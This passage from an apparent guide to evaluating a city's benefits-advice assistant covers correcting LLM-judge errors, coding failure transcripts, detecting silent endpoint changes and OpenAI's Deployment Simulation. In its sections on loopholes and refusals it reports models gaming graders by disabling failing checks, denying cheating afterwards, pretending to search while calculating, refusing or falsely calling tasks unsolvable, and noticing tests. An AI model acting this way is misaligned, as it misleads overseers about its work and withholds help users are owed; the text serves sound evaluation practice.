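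Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of verdicts changed when the language changed. All four judges were most accurate in English, with GPT-4.1 Mini falling from 78.8 to 72.8 percent in Chinese. When the judges compared an English answer with its own Chinese translation, they mostly called a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so they did not have a general preference for English. Some changes may come from faulty translations, since the automatic audit checked features like length and numbers, not meaning. With the 19 riskiest items excluded, 9.1 to 13.8 percent of verdicts still changed. If residents write to the city's assistant in several languages, caseworkers need to check the judge in each.

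### Correcting for the judge's errors

Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it leaves unflagged. The judge's flags are a mixture of bad replies it caught and good replies it flagged by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this mixture as an equation and solves it for the true rate:

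true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12 percent of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 / 0.75, which is 9.3 percent. In 1,000 replies, about 93 are bad. The judge flags 75 of these and 45 of the 907 good replies, for a total of 120.

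*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction in a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers estimated the model's sensitivity as 0.871 and its specificity as 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs, and assumed that these held across 65,704 pairs.

False flags matter most when failures are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge would flag 5 percent of replies even if all were good. If it flagged only 3 percent, the formula would give a negative failure rate, a sign of sampling error or a wrong estimate of specificity. Judges with low sensitivity miss many real failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), judges monitoring a live transaction system caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. At that sensitivity,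 a flagged rate of 10 percent could mean a true failure rate of 29 to 56 percent, though the researchers call this an illustration because they measured patterns rather than individual replies.

The corrected rate also has a wider margin of error than the raw one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If caseworkers in the example above label 200 random replies and the judge scores another 1,000, the corrected rate has a margin of about 5.2 points either way. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of about 4.0 points, so the city would get a more precise estimate without the judge. The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the failure rate directly.

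### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines human and model scores. It takes the judge's average over many replies and adds the human average minus the judge's average on a small labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 12 percent of the 1,000 replies. Of the 200 labelled replies, it flags 26 (13 percent), while caseworkers fail 19 (9.5 percent). The estimated failure rate is 12 + (9.5 − 13), or 8.5 percent.

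A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the estimate as the human rate on the labelled sample plus λ times the difference between the judge's two rates. In this example λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 9.5 + 0.6 × (12 − 13), or 8.9 percent. The margin of error falls to about 3.2 points, which would take about 320 human labels to reach without the judge. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the city's estimate would depend almost entirely on its human labels.

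*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tried prediction-powered inference with labels for 5 percent of items. On two benchmarks, the model rankings correlated at nearly 0.8 with the true rankings, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 89 percent of the time. The standard method needs a labelled sample chosen without regard to the results, so the correction will be wrong if caseworkers label only replies that look suspicious.

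Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the failure rate changes between rounds, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In that case, the city could reuse old labels with this correction, but would need new ones for prediction-powered inference.

Fiedler found that reusing labels across models can badly distort a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. This judge was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, though by too much (14.9 points). The city should therefore label some replies from each version before it compares them.

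### Changing the judge between rounds

Suppose the city's judge flagged 10 percent of replies in March, and a newer judge flags 14 percent in June (invented figures). The assistant may have got worse, or the new judge may be stricter. If the city stored the March replies, it can run the new judge on them. If the new judge flags 13 percent of the March replies, the rise measured by the same judge is 1 percentage point, not 4. The city can also run the new judge on replies that caseworkers have already labelled, to measure its sensitivity and specificity without new human labelling.

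A formula that converts old scores into new ones is a poor substitute for rescoring. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three judge models with their next versions and had both versions score the same research proposals. Between 37 and 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed, and ordinary variation between runs accounted for only part of this. One new judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. For the other two, a linear conversion explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the changes to individual scores.

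Zhang and Yang recommend first testing a new judge on a varied set of examples, using about 200 calls. If the judge no longer distinguishes good examples from bad ones, the team should not use it. If it ranks the examples differently, the team should rescore the old outputs. If all the scores have shifted but the ranking is the same, the team can recalibrate.

A judge can also change without the city's knowledge. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge put 75 answers in one category, then moved 24 of them out when it rescored them a day later. The researchers then pinned the judge's version and rescored the affected comparisons in a single session. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a simple safeguard, which was to rescore the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. One provider withdrew a judge partway through the study, which is another reason to keep the replies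 as well as the scores.

For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled replies. Because the replies never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs with a real version change and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt. A common alternative, repeating a significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

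### When a judge is worth using

Cost is the strongest argument for a judge. At Li's prices, a call to a strong judge costs about $0.0016, so scoring 2,000 conversations a month would cost the city about $3. A caseworker who spent three minutes on each would need 100 hours. Wide coverage also helps find faults confined to one topic. In Li's simulations, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline in one topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

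Model judges are also consistent, since they don't tire and can apply the same rubric to every reply. But they may repeat the same mistake, and scoring more replies won't average it out. Even good judges may be too inaccurate to save human work under the simple correction. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges would beat the same number of human labels used alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

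A judge adds little for the city's 120 probes, because one caseworker could score them all in about six hours. The city could have the judge score all 2,000 live conversations and have caseworkers label a random 200 each month, which would take them about ten hours.

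## Reading transcripts and classifying failures

In the city's invented results, the updated model failed 11 of the 40 uncovered questions. The city can't decide from that number alone whether to rewrite the assistant's instructions, repair its search or correct the answer key, so somebody has to read the transcripts. Social scientists have a procedure for this called open coding, in which readers describe what they see before deriving categories from their descriptions.

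### From free notes to a table of failures

Suppose the city holds back 30 of its 120 probes and reads only transcripts from the other 90, of which 15 failed and 75 passed. It takes all 15 failures, ten random passes and five odd-looking passes, such as very long replies or probes that passed in one run and failed in the next. A caseworker reads each transcript from start to finish and writes a free note, without a list of categories to choose from. Six of the 30 (all invented) might look like this:

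| Probe | Result | What happened | Caseworker's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings limit | Fail | The search returned last year's page, and the reply quoted it | Faithful to the page, but it's the wrong page |
| Partner moving in | Fail | The search timed out, and the reply gave a deadline anyway | Had nothing to go on |
| Daughter's account | Fail | The search returned the right rule, but the reply only explained what savings are | Sounds helpful, never answers |
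| Mooring fee | Fail | The reply applied the rule on house rent to a houseboat | Stretched a real rule |
| Lodger who is a cousin | Fail | The reply matched the amended rule, but the answer key had the old one | Assistant is right, we're wrong |
| Rent paid in cash | Pass | The reply was right but cited a rule about service charges | The script only checks that there is a citation |

One failure often leads to others. If the search returns an old page, the reply may give the wrong limit and then wrong advice about claiming. In *AgentRx* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, annotators therefore noted every failure and marked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. The city can classify each transcript by that earliest unrecovered failure.

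The caseworker next groups the notes into types. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests roughly five to ten types and warns against choosing them before reading the transcripts. In the author's project, an early list left out the failures that proved most common. The book acknowledges that the procedure has little evidence behind it and that nobody has tested the usual advice to start with at least 100 transcripts.

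Each failure type then needs a definition that someone else can apply. To test the definitions, a colleague labels the same 30 transcripts without seeing the first set of labels. Suppose a reply quotes last year's limit even though the search returned both the old page and the new one. One labeler calls this an outdated source and the other calls it a misreading. They agree that "outdated source" applies only if the search didn't return the current page, and they add a type for misreadings in case more turn up. They relabel the transcripts before the team counts the failures of each type.

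| Failure type | Definition | Count | Where to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched rule | Extends a rule to a matter it doesn't cover | 7 of 15 failures | Instructions |
| Outdated source | Repeats an old rule because the search missed the current one | 2 of 15 failures | Search |
| Misreading | Has the current rule but states something else | 1 of 15 failures | Instructions or model |
| Empty search | Gives a ruling although the search returned nothing | 2 of 15 failures | Software |
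| Disguised refusal | Has the right rule but gives no ruling, while appearing to help | 1 of 15 failures | Instructions |
| Wrong key | Correct under the current rules, but the answer key is out of date | 2 of 15 failures | Test suite |
| Unearned pass | Passes despite a fault that the scoring ignores | 1 of 10 random passes, 2 of 5 odd ones | Scoring |

The team can use these counts to decide what to repair first, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many passes are unearned. The team picked some passes because they looked suspicious, so only the randomly chosen ones can be used for an estimate. One of those ten was unearned, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 percent.

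### Seven steps for larger collections

Agent transcripts can run to hundreds of messages, and an evaluator may have thousands of transcripts to analyse. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for doing this. The researchers come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and other organisations. They demonstrate the steps on a cybersecurity test in which models had done unexpectedly badly.

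1. Define the purpose. They wanted to know whether the test had worked as intended.
2. Prepare a database. They removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Explore the logs. Reading low-scoring runs, they found agents that called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed some clear refusals, because models refused in many different words.
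4. Refine the question. The general worry about the test became a question about refusals, with signs that a reader could look for.
5. Develop a scanner, which is an automated method for finding a pattern in transcripts. Theirs was a language model that chose among no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance by rerunning the attempts in which a model refused.

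During validation, the researchers also expanded the definition of "indirect refusal" after finding that some agents had given up and claimed that the task was unsolvable. They report an almost perfect score for the scanner (0.998 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses). The figure deserves some caution because one researcher supplied the labels, the paper gives two different names for the scanner's model, and the team rechecked the revised scanner on the transcripts that had prompted the revision. The researchers acknowledge that much of what is known about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes.

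Dubois and colleagues suggest reading transcripts of runs that barely passed or failed, runs that hit a limit, and suspiciously quick successes. They also advise oversampling rare but serious topics. For the city, that might mean reading every transcript that mentions eviction.

### What reading found that scores did not

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for reading transcripts, using a study of 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, then checked the tasks by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Several of the researchers also worked on the seven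 steps, so the two papers are not independent.

Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five runs rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. These averages imply that agents solved only about 1.6 percent of the flawed tasks in all five runs. The rubric for finding flaws considered only failed runs, so it could not find tasks that let a bad answer pass. Even the corrected score may therefore be too high.

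Broken tools are a common cause of low scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and one cybersecurity test on which results improved by about 10 percent once researchers installed missing software packages. Conflicting instructions can also make a model look incompetent. In one evaluation, the benchmark's instructions were to abstain, while the software around the model encouraged agents to return as much context as possible. The city would create the same conflict if it told its assistant both to decline when the rules don't cover a question and to "always give a helpful answer".

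Refusals are easy to miss when the scoring counts them as ordinary failures. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. In about 30 percent of one model's transcripts, each roughly 800 messages long, nearly all of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so each one looked like a wrong answer. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks. Other models stopped less openly, by declaring a task impossible or giving the user directions instead of continuing. The evidence for these softer refusals is weaker because it rests partly on a scanner that UK AISI had not validated.

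Models with similar scores can also behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 τ-bench tasks in which a simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An operator that expects persistent customers would want to know this before choosing between the two models.

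### Passes earned through loopholes

A loophole lets a model pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. CAISI's *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025) describes two kinds. In solution contamination, an agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have access to, such as a published solution. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic grader without solving the problem, for example by switching off the check that was failing. On one benchmark of 498 software repairs, a model passed five tasks with code that clearly would not have worked as a real repair. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

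Asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for reading its transcripts. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

A correct answer can hide a failure, though some people object that only the answer matters. The resident who pays rent in cash got the right answer, but the assistant cited an unrelated rule. This suggests that it did not take its answer from the current rule, and it may repeat the same answer after the council amends that rule. The city should add a check that the cited passage supports the reply. CAISI would also have the city close the loophole in the test and discard the affected results.

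### Criteria that change during grading

Reading outputs also changes what people count as a failure. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and picks automated checks that match those marks. The practitioners were mostly evaluating a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

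The drift took two forms. People wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of them twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A grader can therefore be consistent while applying a rule they no longer believe in.

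This was a small study with a supplied task and sessions of about an hour, so it is good evidence that criteria drift, but not of how far they usually move or when they settle. The changes are also not always improvements. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may have understood the task better or may have got used to a common fault.

Later work has built tools on this finding. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets users test and refine criteria on a few examples before scoring in bulk. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing outputs, and these often covered things missing from the original rubrics, such as evidence and practicality. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for criteria where solutions diverge, and tests them against outside evidence of quality instead of relying on their consistency with one another.

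A model judge may not follow a revised rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8 percent of verdicts reversed in the test with Gemma, and 32.2 percent in the test with LLaMA. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the rates are low enough that the city should recheck its judge after every change to the rubric.

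### Revising the rubric without spoiling the held-out set

A rubric can't be final before anyone has read the outputs, but if the city revises it on held-out replies, those replies are no longer an independent check. The city should therefore revise the rubric using only the 90 tuning probes.

The team should read replies from both the old and the updated model, because a rubric based on one model's faults may overlook the other's. The model names should be hidden during this reading. When a fresh batch of tuning transcripts reveals no new failure types, the team rescores the earlier transcripts because their grades reflect older criteria. It then freezes the rubric and scores the 30 held-out probes.

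A held-out reply might state the right rule in a way that would frighten a tenant out of claiming, and the rubric might have no item for this. In that case, the team should report the score under the frozen rubric, describe the new fault next to it, and add an item for the next round. The probe moves to the tuning set. If the fault is serious, the city can refuse to release the update, whatever the score.

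### Scanners and the transcripts they miss

CAISI's scanner gives three language models a transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. The rubric includes an "other" category for new kinds of cheating. Each model returns its confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can check them quickly. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. It recommends starting with a scanner that flags too much, since reviewers can discard false alarms but won't see cases the scanner misses.

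Checking only the flagged transcripts shows how many flags are correct, but not how many cases the scanner missed. Suppose the city runs its 90 tuning probes five times and a scanner flags 40 of the 450 transcripts for stretching a rule. Caseworkers confirm 30 of them, a precision of 75 percent. They then read a random 41 of the 410 unflagged transcripts and find two more cases, which suggests about 20 in all 410. The scanner's recall is therefore about 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. With so few unflagged transcripts read, the true recall could be anywhere from about 30 to over 90 percent.

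In the τ-bench study, two models that scanned for flawed tasks had high recall (92 and 96 percent) but a precision of only 66 and 73 percent, measured against the researchers' own review. They are therefore useful for choosing what to read, but not for producing the final count. False alarms can also overwhelm a team in daily use. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a study of an educational service, the number of test cases flagged for poor output fell from 459 to 50 after calibration. The number would also have fallen if the evaluators had stopped detecting failures, so the study also tracked how many egregious cases they caught.

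Evaluators have few examples of rare behaviours to check a scanner against. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) addresses this with manually reviewed transcripts. Some show behaviour such as cheating or deliberate underperformance, and others are harmless runs for comparison. METR prompted the behaviour in some cases.

### Subjective judgement and double coding

Classifying failures from transcripts is partly subjective, because two people can read the same transcript differently. Double coding, in which a second reader applies the definitions independently, measures how much they differ. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of flawed τ-bench tasks with one from Amazon researchers. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which gives a kappa of 0.64, far better than chance. The nine disputed tasks are still enough to change an agent's score noticeably.

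People who read transcripts agree more easily on what happened than on why. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), two people gave the same label 78 percent of the time overall, but only 65 percent of the time for the cause of a problem. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 transcripts. The paper treats the failure types that depend most on judgement as less certain, which seems right. Agreement on one question also doesn't show that the labels for another are reliable. For *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), two researchers reached a kappa of 0.81 on what agents were doing at each turn, but only one researcher classified why 67 attempts had failed.

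High agreement can also come from a shared starting point. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted the labels and two people reviewed them, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. Seeing the same draft may have made their answers more alike. The city's second caseworker should therefore work without seeing any earlier labels.

If the city can spare only one reader, it can check that reader's consistency by having them label some transcripts a second time without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with sentences from research papers, and its two annotators repeated their earlier label on 61 and 67 of 80 items. This check doesn't measure whether other readers would agree with the labels.

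Double coding can expose a vague definition, but two caseworkers from the same office may share a mistaken view of a rule, or both overlook a type of failure that nobody has defined. An outsider such as the tenants' adviser is more likely to notice either problem. The caseworkers may also agree on the wrong cause, which the city can test directly. If they think the assistant quoted last year's savings limit because the search failed to find the current page, the team can supply that page by hand and rerun the probe several times. If the assistant still quotes the old limit, repairing the search won't be enough.

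## Observation of models in use

If the city tests its assistant only when it plans a change, it will miss unplanned ones, such as the vendor altering the model between rounds of testing or residents asking about new topics. To look for such changes, the city can send the same questions to the live assistant at intervals. It can also run real past conversations through a new model before release to estimate how often that model will fail in use.

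### Asking the same questions again

Researchers began retesting ChatGPT soon after its launch. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks in monthly and daily runs. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), published a few months later, got far more attention. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

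All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique written soon afterwards, also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The critique concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability. Developers build most of a model's capabilities in a long and costly first stage of training, which they don't repeat, and regularly adjust its behaviour afterwards with cheaper fine-tuning.

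Chen and colleagues' revised study includes 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" about 99 percent of the time, which gives a score of about 50 percent on a set with equal numbers of primes and composites. It had also stopped working through the problem when asked to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

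The revised test doesn't settle the dispute, because its composite numbers were easier than the critique's. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95 percent of composites have a factor below 30. The critique excluded composites with factors that small. The March version may therefore have recognised even numbers and multiples of 5 as composite without being able to test harder numbers. The objection about capability seems right, but as the critique points out, a product can break whether or not capability has declined. The study compared two labelled versions, so it isn't evidence that a model changed without notice.

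The city can avoid the original mistake by keeping both covered and uncovered questions in every repeated test. If a test included only uncovered questions, an assistant that referred everyone to a caseworker would get a perfect score.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily evaluation of current models using about 100 short tests, such as naming a bird or decoding a word. A full run costs about $50. Over two weeks in August, the ranking of the leading models changed from day to day, which the researchers take as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. However, each model answers each test only once per run. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 72, a gap of about one test, so ordinary variation between runs could easily reverse their order. A trial in July gives better evidence of a real change, because GPT-5.6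 Sol's results appeared to worsen within days and OpenAI reported on July 29 that it had changed the model.

### Detecting a changed endpoint

An endpoint is the address to which software sends its requests for a particular model. Finding out whether an endpoint has changed can be much cheaper than finding out whether its answers are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts several times to a reference copy of the model and to the endpoint. The similarity of two replies to a prompt is the number of positions in which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is then

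average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the models are the same, replies from different sets resemble each other about as much as replies from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. The tester shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time to see how large a distance chance alone could produce. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

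The test had a median power of 77.4 percent to detect changes such as watermarking or lower-precision parameters when it used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. The city has no reference copy of its vendor's model, but it can compare new replies with ones it saved earlier from the same endpoint.

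Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to its most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the one token the model picks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average each token's log probability over the repeats, compare the averages with earlier ones, and use a permutation test to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

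In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model from its replies alone. They don't rely on log probabilities because only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Instead, they look for prompts on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so that a tiny change in the model makes one of them appear every time. To find these prompts, they send many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt for 78 percent of 131 endpoints. The method works best at very low temperatures, which some reasoning models don't allow.

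This table gives each method's AUROC, which here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher "change" score than an unchanged one. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUROC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Prompts with nearly tied answers | 0.90 | $2.20 |

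The first three results come from one experiment and the last from another with more models, so small differences between them mean little. Many of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of extra training, which probably explains why Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its developers' own tests.

On live endpoints, researchers rarely learn whether an alarm was right. Researchers ran log probability tracking hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier alarms, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. The method based on tied answers detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

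### False alarms and delay

A monitor that runs an independent test every hour with a 5 percent significance threshold would raise more than one false alarm a day on average, even if nothing had changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as change-point detection, which aims to find a lasting shift quickly while limiting false alarms.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that adds up evidence over time instead of judging each test separately. It sends 800 short requests, compares the replies with a baseline, and raises an alarm once the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. In controlled trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. A cut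 in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. One provider confirmed that an alarm in December 2025 coincided with a hardware change. Another provider's endpoint set off an alarm at nearly every check, and an operator would struggle to spot a harmful update in that much variation.

The city can apply the same reasoning to its anchor probes. In an invented example, 30 of its 40 anchors always pass, and each of the other ten passes 80 percent of the time. If the city runs them daily and raises an alarm at 35 passes or fewer, it can expect about 12 false alarms a year. If it waits for two such days in a row, it can expect one about every two and a half years. But if an update lowers the pass rate of those ten probes to 50 percent, the city will detect the drop after 1.6 days on average with the one-day rule and 4.2 days with the two-day rule.

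An alarm about the endpoint doesn't show whether residents are getting worse answers. The vendor may have triggered it by changing only its hardware, and the assistant may get worse while the endpoint stays the same, for instance because somebody broke the search index. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to run a fuller investigation. That would suit the city well, since it could check the endpoint every hour and run the anchors through the whole assistant every day.

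Evaluators can also watch for harm directly, but that requires labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with labels from another model, which shortened the average time to an alarm. Even so, when questions became harder at step 200 of one experiment, the alarm came at about step 498 on average.

### How Deployment Simulation works

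Fixed questions can reveal a change, but they are a poor guide to how often a new model will fail with real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published on June 16, presents Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating this in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

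1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and removes the old reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
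4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grading instructions for each, and measures how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model. It checks whether it missed any kind of failure, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast was.

Suppose a resident asks the city's assistant about savings, gets an answer, and then asks whether a mooring fee counts as rent. To replay the second question, the evaluator keeps the old model's answer about savings in the conversation and has the updated model answer the question about the fee.

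OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of failure, of which eleven concerned prohibited or harmful content, such as hate or harassment, and nine concerned misconduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. A GPT-5 model graded the conversations.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its forecasts before the release, then improved its software and filed new ones afterwards. The new forecasts are still a fair test because the team froze them before any member had seen the real rates.

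### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This table shows how often each method correctly forecast whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common, over three launches. The row without extremism is calculated from the published results.

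| Comparisons | Deployment Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Half of the challenging prompts' misses in the first row were on extremism. Those prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so they couldn't indicate a direction. This is a real weakness of a small, hand-picked set, but outside that category the gap between the two methods is much smaller than the gap between 92 and 54 percent. With so few comparisons, the gap could easily be smaller or larger on future launches.

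The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2.

For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was no better overall than assuming that every failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Its forecasts were closer to the actual rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. Developers learn which categories changed that much only after release, so they can't use this advantage to decide which forecasts to trust.

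To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation should reproduce the real rates, apart from chance. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The city should run this check first. If the current assistant fails more or less often in a replay than in the original conversations, the city should repair the replay software before using it to judge an update.

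A forecast and the later rate can agree and both be wrong, because the same graders produced them. A grader that misses half of all invented facts before release will probably miss about as many after it. Caseworkers would still need to label a sample of the city's replies.

### Test awareness, rare failures and agents

Replayed conversations seem to reduce evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

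The model's reasoning gave similar results. It explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of simulated ones, compared with 1.2 to 26.8 percent in two groups of traditional alignment evaluations. Reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations, 0.08 percent of simulated ones, and 0.8 to 76 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations. A model could recognize a test without saying so, but these results are good evidence that replays contain few visible signs of a test.

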